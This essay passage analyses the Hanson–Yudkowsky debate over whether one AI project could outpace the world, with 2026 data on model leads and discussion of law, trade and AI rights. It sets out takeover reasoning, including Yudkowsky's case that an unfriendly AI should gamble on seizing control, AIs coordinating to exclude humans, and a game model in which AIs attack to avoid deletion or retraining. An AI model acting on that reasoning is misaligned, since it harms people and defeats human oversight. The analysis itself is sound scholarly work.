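Brain emulations ("ems") would make the race even less stable. At 10,000 times human speed, ems do almost a year of thinking in fifty minutes. Suppose one country finds a way to make its ems 50% faster, fifty minutes before anybody else. In that time its ems do about eighteen months of work while its rivals' ems do twelve, and they may use the extra six months to find further improvements. A one-day lead would amount to about 27 years of thinking at the original em speed.

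Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because he thought somebody would use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI first. He also conceded that if the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would give their owners no special advantage. Hanson was pleased that Yudkowsky seemed finally to have reached his central argument. He asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming that one team could make everything on site and double its capacity in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that production was not the point, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity might be enough to run a large team of ems.

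This reply changes the argument considerably, because a project that already owned enough computers when it made its breakthrough would not need a self-sufficient economy. Such an economy still looks very far away, and nobody has built a factory of the kind Drexler imagined. The project could instead put off buying anything important until it was far ahead.

### Should a leader rent out its best researchers?

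A project that kept its discoveries to itself would give up the money it could earn by selling them. Hanson had used this opportunity cost to argue that the first project with cheap ems would have no special advantage in research. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson replied that if buying wholesale from oneself were so valuable, firms would join huge cooperatives to supply one another at cost. In fact, conglomerates often handle their internal prices badly, and most work better after they break up.

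Shulman shifted the argument from the cost of research to its results. He argued that while only one project knows how to make a cheap em, each dollar it spends on research brings a far higher return than a rival's dollar.

Suppose the leader could rent out an em researcher for $100 an hour. An hour of the researcher's work would produce an improvement worth $110 on a rival's inferior design, but one worth $300 on the leader's design, which a million workers already run on. As Hanson said, the leader gives up $100 by keeping the researcher, but it gains $300. The rental price also leaves out the harm to the leader if the researcher helps a rival catch up. A firm can therefore gain a great deal by using its best researchers itself, even though it gives up the rent they would bring in.

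Hanson's argument is stronger when the leader sells access to its best system. AI companies rent their models to almost anybody, and a rival's programmers can use them to write code. All the companies then have access to similar machine labour, and a model's owner is ahead mainly through its secret methods and the number of computers it controls. If a company keeps its best model off the market, rivals cannot use it, and the situation is closer to the one Shulman described.

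Borrowing could also be harder than Hanson's side assumed. When Miller said that a promising rival could raise all the money it wanted, Shulman pointed out that lenders have to expect repayment. A project planning a private intelligence explosion might promise enormous interest, but if it succeeded, its creditors could not make it pay.

### Can AIs share what they learn?

On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described the future he thought Hanson had in mind, in which many specialised AIs would each do a few jobs at least as well as people and trade knowledge and skills with one another. Yudkowsky thought such AIs were unlikely. He argued that a single human ability draws on many parts of the brain, just as making a toaster draws on many parts of an economy, and an economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers. A machine able to replace a biologist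 would therefore be able to learn many other jobs.

Yudkowsky also thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept of it, and neither can use the other's directly. AI researchers in 2008 shared collections of examples, but each new program learned from them by itself, which would become easier as computing got cheaper. An AI's improvements to its own code would be even harder to transfer to a system with a different design, and no AI could install them in a human brain. He expected a takeoff to have begun by the time AIs understood AI theory well enough to translate improvements for one another.

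Hanson replied on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually appear in many forms and then settle on a few. For example, early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once a standard form emerges, firms compete over small variations on it, and those that stick with an unusual design tend to be left behind. He thought AI researchers' systems were incompatible because the researchers were more interested in writing papers than in building products, and he expected commercial developers to work harder to share.

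Each man was partly right about this. AI companies settled on similar designs, as Hanson expected, and the Transformer became a standard. But the models are general, as Yudkowsky predicted, and developers usually cannot move a skill directly from one model's network into another's. Instead, a company can train its model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, so ordinary text serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would lack. The model being trained still has to do its own learning, but it gets much better examples.

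### How long leads last

Epoch AI now measures leads among AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since early 2024, and models have typically stayed at the top for about seven weeks. These figures are for models, though, so a company can keep its lead when its newer model overtakes its older one.

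The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, compares companies using ratings from people who vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the standard formula for such ratings, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424 points, and voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. However, voters may not notice differences that matter for difficult research.

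The gap between closed and open-weight models shows how soon the rest of the world can have its own copy of a model similar to the best closed one. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's service, whereas anybody can download and run an open-weight model. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back one had to go to find a date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. A similar analysis in October 2025 put the average since January 2023 at three months.

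Other measurements give a wider range. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on computer-security tasks and found that it matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The open models in AISI's previous tests had lagged by six to ten months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at such tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar estimate for the model's successor, GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models* separates public tests, which developers can see and prepare for, from private ones.

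| Measurement | Tasks | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Many kinds | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
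| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that open models are somewhat weaker than they look. Even so, every estimate of the gap is below a year, which is much closer to what Hanson expected than to one project leaving everyone else behind. But these estimates are in calendar time, from a period when people still directed most research. A lead of the same few months would matter far more if the leading company's research had sped up many times over.

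### Leaks and suppliers

The most obvious way advances spread is deliberate release. Z.ai and other companies publish their models' weights, and researchers publish papers. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them. Rivals can also distill a model if they collect enough of its answers, so a company that sells access can be copied even if it never reveals its code. Companies forbid this in their terms of service, but they cannot easily tell a rival's questions from a customer's. Nobody has a good measure of how much each route contributes, and some companies may have made similar discoveries on their own.

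The leading companies also depend heavily on outsiders for hardware. Even those that design their own AI chips have relied on specialised manufacturers to make them, above all TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its most advanced machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, far more than the single megawatt Yudkowsky had in mind. Spending is also rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If a company growing at that rate held its spending steady instead, after a year its computing budget would be a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

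Much of the money comes from outside as well. Anthropic, for example, went public in November 2026, turning to outside investors who expect to share in its profits. UberTool, by contrast, was supposed to grow in secret through its own improvements. But outside money could also buy the computers that later let a company do without new investors.

### The models that companies keep back

These measurements leave out systems that outsiders cannot test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for the news site Axios. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. One proposal is to keep the strongest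 systems inside the leading companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

Withholding a model weakens several of the forces Hanson relied on. Rivals cannot rent the model or train their own on its answers. Open-weight developers may also be further behind the true frontier than the table suggests, as Epoch AI acknowledges. If the withheld model is good at AI research, its owner can use it for that research while everyone else has to use the previous generation of models.

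The companies still differ from UberTool in three ways. At least two of them have such models, so a large gap between the public and private frontiers need not mean a large gap between the leaders. They also reveal what their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Mills describes an unreleased OpenAI model that helped to solve hundreds more problems. Rivals who learn that something is possible can direct their own research toward it, even if nobody tells them how it works. Finally, the companies hold models back mainly because they cannot control them well, which also limits how far they can trust those models with their own research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

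### What independence would take

Yudkowsky's calculation about the team that makes 1% of its own progress also shows what would have to change for one project to outgrow the world. Suppose a project can speed up some of the work behind each improvement but must wait for outsiders to do the rest at their usual pace. If the work it can speed up originally took a fraction p of the total time, and that work becomes S times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/S) times as fast. Computer designers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

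| Share of the work inside the project | Overall speed if inside work is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if inside work is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |

A project that does half the work itself can at most double its speed, however clever its AI becomes. This limit supports Hanson as long as outsiders do a substantial part of the work. But with very fast AI, raising the project's own share from 90% to 99% makes it about nine times as fast. A leader could therefore look ordinary for years and then pull away quickly once its AI took over the last few human jobs, which is the instability Yudkowsky warned about.

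For a company to outgrow the world through software without trading with it, AI would have to choose research questions, run the experiments and judge the results with very little human help. Algorithms would also have to keep improving on the computers the company already had, without ever larger experiments. The company would need enough money to operate without selling its best systems, and it would have to keep its discoveries from employees who might leave and governments that might demand them. AI companies still buy more chips every year, which suggests they expect to need them.

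Independence in hardware is much harder. A company would need robots and factories that could make chips, the machines that make chips, and the power stations to run them, without the thousands of specialised firms that do this now. Hanson's argument against autarky is strongest here. Yet a leading company might not need to make its own hardware, because its existing computers would keep working for years if the electricity stayed on. If software alone could give it a decisive lead in that time, its suppliers could no longer constrain it by withholding chips, even if it still couldn't make them itself.

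## Would law, property and trade restrain machine minds?

A project that no longer needed its suppliers would have little reason to honour its contracts with them. Hanson thought a project was unlikely to become that independent, and expected many machine minds that still depended on one another. Even then, people might not be safe, since machines could trade among themselves and take what people owned. Hanson answered that the law machines needed among themselves would also protect people.

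### Law before values

Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). When he asked his law and economics students what robots they would want, most chose weak, short-lived ones that would stay below them in status. Two dozen experts at a workshop accepted impressive robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He argued that people who have to move abroad look for a country where they can sell their skills, buy what they like cheaply, and live without much fear of theft or violence, rather than comparing how each country's inhabitants answer surveys about values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, because people would have few skills to sell and would mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson expected the "retirement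 income" from that property to buy people a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

Many readers asked why the robots would not exterminate people. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted the next day, Hanson replied that the rest of society could rob or kill its retirees today and does not. Plotters would find it hard to agree on a victim, and their success would make the next plot easier, so everybody would have to fear being next. He quoted his own 1994 essay, in which short people think of killing all the tall people one night but realise that the blond people might be killed the week after. A well-integrated group is safer because its members would hear of the plan early, retaliate, and suggest other victims. Hanson therefore thought it unwise to banish uploads (his earlier word for ems) to space or to treat them as property.

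His reassurance applied only if the robots remained integrated in society and gained power gradually, respecting the law at each step. A local takeoff would break the second condition, so his argument does not establish that people would survive one. The comparison with retirees is also imperfect. Nearly everyone has a personal reason to protect the old because they expect to grow old themselves, but no machine expects to become human.

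Usefulness and wealth have not always protected minorities, either. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a Virginia Law Review article, describes how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out the wealthiest Jewish merchants. It took everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. The persecution damaged trade, as Hanson's argument would predict, but the damage did not stop it.

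One of Hanson's readers pointed out that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on LessWrong, adds that people gain from trading with the world economy, but would gain far more if it were devoted to pleasing them. Hanson answered this kind of argument on grounds of feasibility in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested aiming for AI systems whose values, and those of any systems they built, could be proved to stay benign. Hanson thought even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls. He thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. But the older generation would need a court that still enforced those contracts after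 the younger one had become much stronger.

### Could the machines leave people out?

Yudkowsky doubted that law among machines would extend to people. He told Hanson that even if many AI projects developed at the same pace and traded with one another, they might reach their own compromise, take off together and "eat the biosphere".

They returned to this on 9 December 2008, in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" Yudkowsky had written that if people were truly selfish, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing. Hanson answered that economists understood quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would not be vast. Yudkowsky explained that he had meant selfish humans, who cannot watch all their agents at once. AIs, he argued, could monitor every investment at the same time and inspect their advisers' source code. He feared them because they would coordinate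 so well, and he thought they could easily "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

Hanson's later argument about retirees relies on coordination being difficult and on each plotter's fear of being next. Machines that could read one another's code would pose a serious problem for this argument, because they might agree to rob only humans and check that nobody planned to go further. However, nobody can yet interpret the leading models reliably, so one model could not easily verify another's intentions.

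*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a writer whom Hanson had partly persuaded, argues that the option to trade lowers the penalty needed to deter powerful machines from theft. Suppose a field is worth $1 million to a machine, and its owner would grow crops worth $100,000 on it. If the only alternative to theft were leaving the owner to farm the field, the machine would gain from stealing it unless theft cost more than $900,000. But the machine could also rent the field for $200,000, which the owner would gladly accept. Theft would then save it only $200,000, so a much smaller penalty would deter the machine.

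In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson gave a reason to expect machines to pay such rents. He pointed out that a few companies could in principle own every word and charge for its use, but nobody would enforce such a right. He thought future societies would likewise refuse to give most of their income to a few "ancients", meaning survivors from an earlier age. But they would probably still enforce limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then receive a tiny fraction of a vast income. If the economy grew a millionfold, a thousandth of it would be worth a thousand times everything the world produces today.

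Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject a legal system that favoured the ancients. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. He needed an answer, because a majority that can cancel a large claim can also cancel a small one. A small claim is safer only because the majority gains less by cancelling it, and cancelling it becomes easier as people lose the ability to resist.

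### Total tech wars

Hanson also thought that people could bring about the outcome they feared by talking about AI as a war. In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, he wrote that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and even as a total war in which the other side will accept only complete victory. People who believe this stop cooperating, suppress dissent, and put everything into growing and fighting. In Hanson's view, a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does. It may look peaceful for years if each side's best strategy is to grow first and build weapons at the end.

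He accepted that a group with a sudden breakthrough in brain emulation might turn its wealth into military power if it thought it was at war. But the only connection he saw between emulations and war was that the winners could gain a great deal. He preferred firms to seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves become dependent on one another. He added that governments had wasted money on many technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

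Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" and called such situations "winner take all". He thought they came from the technology itself, whatever people called them. In the comments he asked Hanson to imagine an AI with unfriendly goals and a decisive lead. It could get 10 units of what it valued by sharing technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. Even if failure would leave it with nothing, it should attempt a takeover as long as the chance of success was above 1%.

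Hanson replied that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but that Yudkowsky still had to show why AI would be so much more winner-take-all than any earlier technology. The payoffs don't show this, because they are based on the assumption that the AI already has the lead. Law could restrain the AI only before then, while others could still stop it and it had more to gain from years of trade than from a risky attack.

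Before Hanson replied, Yudkowsky had also distinguished three kinds of technological landscape.

| Landscape | If participants keep discoveries to themselves | If they share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | One pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Cliffs, or progress that is hard to share | One can dominate | One can still dominate, after one more discovery or by leaving the pact |

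Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the somewhat steep landscape and AI in the one with cliffs. He argued that belief in a total war could bring one about only in the somewhat steep landscape, because only there does the outcome depend on whether people share. So far, AI companies' short leads suggest a smooth or somewhat steep landscape more than one with cliffs. Beliefs could also matter before anybody reached a cliff, because rivals who think they are already at war are unlikely to sign binding agreements. Yudkowsky mentioned such agreements, which participants might enforce by examining source code or by continuous monitoring.

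### The case for a singleton

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky argued that having the option of supreme power does not show how its holder would use it. A singleton could be a world government with its own army, or a galactic operating system that the population controls by an 80% majority vote, and it might never interfere with how people live.

A future without a singleton seemed "obviously abhorrent" to Yudkowsky. He argued that if many parties can attack one another, they all have to spend huge amounts on defence. If no central system sells off the universe's unclaimed resources, everyone races to seize them, and most of the future belongs to whoever spreads fastest. Hanson himself had described this race in his paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons". Yudkowsky added that a ban on slavery works only if somebody can stop owners from doing certain things with their own computers.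 He imagined a sadist who owned and tortured an enormous population of minds in a remote star system.

Yudkowsky was right that property rights alone would not prevent such crimes, and might even protect them. But law does not always require a single decision-maker. Countries abolished legal slavery without a world government, although it took them a long time and they never fully ended the practice.

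Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the right sort, but he was wary of the war they might have to fight to create one. To him, announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like declaring war on everybody else. Yudkowsky objected that his project had not harmed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket. He also wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection, rather than adopt his own values. Hanson answered that many people would regard the attempt as an act of war whatever values the AI had, and that if AIs could not take over easily, such announcements could cause serious conflict needlessly.

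Yudkowsky said that if he was wrong and minds could not improve fast enough to take over, he would try to have uploads set up a constitution under majority control. He asked Hanson for a similar fallback. Hanson said that he would fight in a total war, and that under Yudkowsky's assumptions he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

### Workers who cannot pay for their hardware

Shulman tested Hanson's reliance on property in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" on 23 November. He started from Hanson's assumption that firms would copy ems until wages fell almost to the cost of running one. An em that rented its hardware would then have nothing to spare. If a slightly more productive em could pay a higher rent, the old one would lose its hardware and stop existing. Ems earning so little also couldn't afford thousands of hours of retraining. Investors would instead train one copy, duplicate it, and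 let the new copies displace the rest.

Shulman imagined millions of copies of an emulated programmer called Alice running in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them all. They could use politics or violence to save themselves, and many other ems would expect the same fate and might join them. He concluded that ems would probably seize their owners' wealth unless the owners had reliable ways to make them obey. But owners with that much control could also use their ems to create a singleton.

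Hanson replied the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that people with ordinary personalities, in poor cultures, had accepted slavery, starvation, and the killing of unproductive old people, and that most of those cultures were not totalitarian. Owners might have to promise ems a retirement, perhaps in a cheap, slow virtual reality. But he thought societies that avoided such promises and rarely suffered revolts would have a competitive advantage. He suggested several ways to prevent revolts:

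- build in hardware that tracks and disables bodies due for repossession;
- introduce better versions slowly, so that rebels find it hard to agree on a time;
- keep copies that will become obsolete together on separate hardware;
- train copies of the same person in several different skills, so that some of them survive each change;
- choose ems that have never revolted, even in simulated tests;
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

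A revolt can succeed only if many ems lose their livelihoods at about the same time, regard eviction as death, and can act together. Most of Hanson's measures make this harder without making the ems generally obedient. Shulman's claim that such control would also make a singleton possible assumes that whatever stops ems from resisting eviction would also make them help with a conquest. An em that accepts eviction might still refuse to do so.

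However, the last two measures come close to what Shulman had in mind. An owner who can test copies until one never rebels, and can persuade a mind to switch off its own copies, could choose soldiers the same way. Hanson's argument also depends on the police siding with the owners, and they may not if they are ems who expect to be evicted themselves. Shulman asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these methods to take control. In the reprinted exchange, Hanson gave no probability and asked for the detailed model behind the fear. Shulman said that explaining it would take several posts.

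The answer also affects people who never become ems. In Hanson's scenario they would live on income from capital, much of it hardware rented to ems, so they too would lose their income if a revolt succeeded.

### Comparative advantage

People who still had to work would depend on what they could sell to machines. Economists often answer fears about this with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much other work they give up to do each job. Under that condition, a machine and a person could both gain by dividing the work of designing and inspecting parts, even if the machine were better at both.

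| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both designing and inspecting. But if one inspection trades for two designs, a person who spends an hour doing two inspections gets four designs instead of making one. The machine gives four designs for two inspections that would have taken it the time it needs to make ten. Both gain, however good the machine becomes at both jobs, as long as its time is scarce and the person still gives up fewer designs per inspection than the machine does.

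Even if the principle holds, the person may earn too little to live on. In this example, an hour of the person's work saves six minutes of the machine's, so nobody would pay more for it than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $10 an hour, the person's hourly wage is at most $1, and if cheaper chips cut the price of machine time to ten cents an hour, that limit falls to one cent. Food may not become cheaper as quickly, because farms and data centres may compete for the same land and energy.

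Trade also takes time and effort. In Yudkowsky's dialogue about early humans, the sceptic cites Ricardo to argue that humans will trade ideas with chimpanzees, even if the chimpanzees are worse at everything. The other speaker replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. Trading with people might be similarly slow and laborious for a machine that thinks a million times as fast.

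Comparative advantage does not protect property either. It explains why trading with another party can be better than leaving it alone, but a much stronger party can also take what it wants. Yudkowsky's choice between 10 and 1,000 is about taking, so showing that trade would be profitable does not refute it.

### Rights for AI systems

In an article first circulated in 2024, Salib and Goldstein try to show that trade could be worth more than robbery to both humans and AI systems. They point out that AI systems are currently property, so their owners may delete or retrain them at will. An AI with its own long-term goals would then have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to strike before it could. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game with illustrative payoffs.

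| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, since they already expect people to shut them down. A promise not to fight would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

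Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. They think political rights are probably unnecessary. An AI could agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing power, for example, and a court could enforce this small bargain. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

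The article ignores discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and says that including it would generally just require more trades. This is wrong if the discount applies to every round. If each round is worth a fraction d less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, all future trade is worth 3,000, and attacking remains better. A discount below 0.06% is easy to imagine if a round takes an hour, but would be very low if a round takes a year.

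Conflict is also possible when trade is worth more than attack. A side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side's chance of attacking is below one half. Hanson's warning about total war applies here, since each side may attack simply because it expects the other to.

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war also find that trade makes war less likely. This is good evidence about groups that could not easily do without each other, but it may not apply to machines that can replace human workers.

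Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing valuable to offer. They hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable for a long time, and they think people may stay better at some delicate physical tasks. The scheme also works only if trade has no foreseeable end. If both sides know which trade will be the last profitable one, each has a reason to attack at that point, which gives the other a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. The scheme covers only AIs of moderate power, because a system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people.

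Hanson's retirees, by contrast, have no labour to sell and rely on machines to enforce property rights for the machines' own benefit. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, so their model leaves this protection out. Trade could therefore protect people while their work is valuable, and law among machines could protect them later. Neither trade nor law would restrain a single AI that needed no partners.

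### Keeping property and losing influence

People could also lose control without a sudden takeoff, and without any AI wanting power or breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for example when companies run largely by AI use their wealth to influence legislation.

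This is a strong objection to relying on law, because legislatures can lawfully change property rights through taxes, regulation or expropriation. It also applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, since AIs that own property could gradually accumulate most of it. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs might use their new rights to gain power, but think the incentives to keep the peace would outweigh this risk. However, the argument about gradual disempowerment is a forecast based on incentives, and people would still have votes and could act while those votes counted.

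Hanson has since emphasized kinship more. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists a 2023 article, "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", and he often describes AIs as humanity's descendants. He thinks people who fear that AIs' values will drift should fear the same of their own distant descendants. Human descendants, though, would still need food, air and a habitable planet, and machines might not need them.

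In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if machines could do all the work and human owners kept their wealth, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and inequality could keep growing. They suggested that only a highly progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that they took for granted that people would stay in control and that their property rights would last.

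Even if Mowshowitz is wrong about that, secure property rights help only people who own something. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected people as a group to grow rich from their investments, but wrote that those without assets, charity or government support might starve. He has also suggested that people buy insurance against machines taking most jobs. This could help people who own little, but only if insurers still paid out when machines did most of the work and perhaps ran the courts.

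## How did later writers recast the dispute?

Law and trade can restrain machine minds only while several parties are strong enough to enforce the rules. The 2008 debate did not settle whether several such parties would remain after a takeoff. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano each returned to the question. Between 2013 and 2021, the argument shifted from who would gain the advantage to how fast the world would change.

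### Returns on reinvested thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his case in terms of investment in a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which he and Hanson reprint near the end of their ebook. The report is about the return on cognitive reinvestment, in which a mind uses some of its thinking to get larger or faster hardware, or a better design, so that it can think more or better. Yudkowsky asked how much extra thinking each investment yields, and how quickly the return falls as the easy improvements run out.

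Hanson had complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky's ideas had too little contact with growth economics and historical data, and Yudkowsky's report partly addressed this complaint. In it, he proposed that people on every side write down explicit curves relating investment to return and say which ones they think are inconsistent with the historical record. He left most of that work for later.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was again human evolution, but he now drew more from it. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection favors a larger brain only if each small enlargement soon leads to more surviving offspring. If the brain's design had stayed the same, each extra gram should have been worth less than the one before, and growth should have stopped once the benefit of another gram no longer outweighed the energy it used. Instead, brains in the human line roughly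 tripled in size over a few million years. Yudkowsky inferred that better designs kept raising the value of additional tissue, so that the combined returns on design and tissue did not fall steeply over this range. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a later conversation, he described this method as going from a historical observation to a lower bound on the returns curve.

This is a better argument than the one he made in 2008, because it explains why continued growth is informative. But early humans competed with one another, so a larger brain may have remained an advantage because everyone else's was getting larger too. In that case, the growth is weaker evidence that the extra thinking was useful for anything else. The bound also applies to natural selection acting on brains, and engineers working on software might face better or worse returns. And since it concerns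 the returns to thinking in general, it could not show whether a single project would gain them.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger public. Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the numerator, is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from its builders, the rest of the world or the system itself. It is close to Yudkowsky's idea of optimization. Recalcitrance, the denominator, is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort brings little progress. It covers the diminishing returns that Hanson had accused foom enthusiasts of leaving out.

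Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. Reaching it need not cause a sudden takeoff. Suppose outsiders contribute a constant one unit of effort, the system contributes I units, and recalcitrance is a constant R. Then dI/dt = (1 + I)/R, and a system that starts from zero follows I = e^(t/R) − 1. If it reaches the crossover (I = 1) after five years, it reaches 3 after ten years and 7 after fifteen. Total effort doubles every five years both before and after the crossover. A takeoff lasting days therefore requires recalcitrance that is very low or drops sharply.

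Bostrom thought AI might improve rapidly once it neared human level. Programmers might lack only one last insight, or computers might already be plentiful when the right software arrived. A system that learned to read well could also quickly absorb a great deal of existing knowledge. He thought a fast takeoff (minutes to days) or a moderate one (months or years) was more likely than a slow one (decades or centuries).

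Bostrom then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. His answer depended on how long the takeoff lasted compared with the gap between projects. A project with a one-year lead would finish a week-long takeoff before any other project began, whereas many projects would go through a takeoff lasting decades together. To estimate likely gaps, he looked at how long different countries took to build nuclear weapons and rockets, which was often years.

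This comparison isolates a point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky had talked past each other. In June 2008 Hanson had assumed that leads would shrink as growth sped up, whereas Bostrom compared historical gaps between rivals with the length of a machine-speed takeoff. If the rivals' own AI speeds up their research and copying, past gaps overstate how long they would take to catch up. A party may also fail to use its lead. For example, the United States did not take over the world while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

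Bostrom also took brain emulation, Hanson's favourite route, seriously. He thought designed AI would probably arrive before emulations, but that even if emulations came first and produced no single winner, a later AI might still produce one.

### Why Hanson still didn't see it

Hanson replied in 2014 with a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". He accepted that smarter machines might speed up the economy greatly and unevenly, but he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else put together, when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could.

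Hanson did not think feedback overcame this objection. Better software helps people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project, the project gains little on them. The project could keep its discoveries to itself to stop others from building on them, but it would also give up the revenue it needed to grow. Hanson regarded intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, each of which uses many separate modules. A broadly better innovator would need better versions of thousands of modules, which he thought was far more work than a project on the scale of the first nuclear weapons could do. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will forge it and use it to rule the town.

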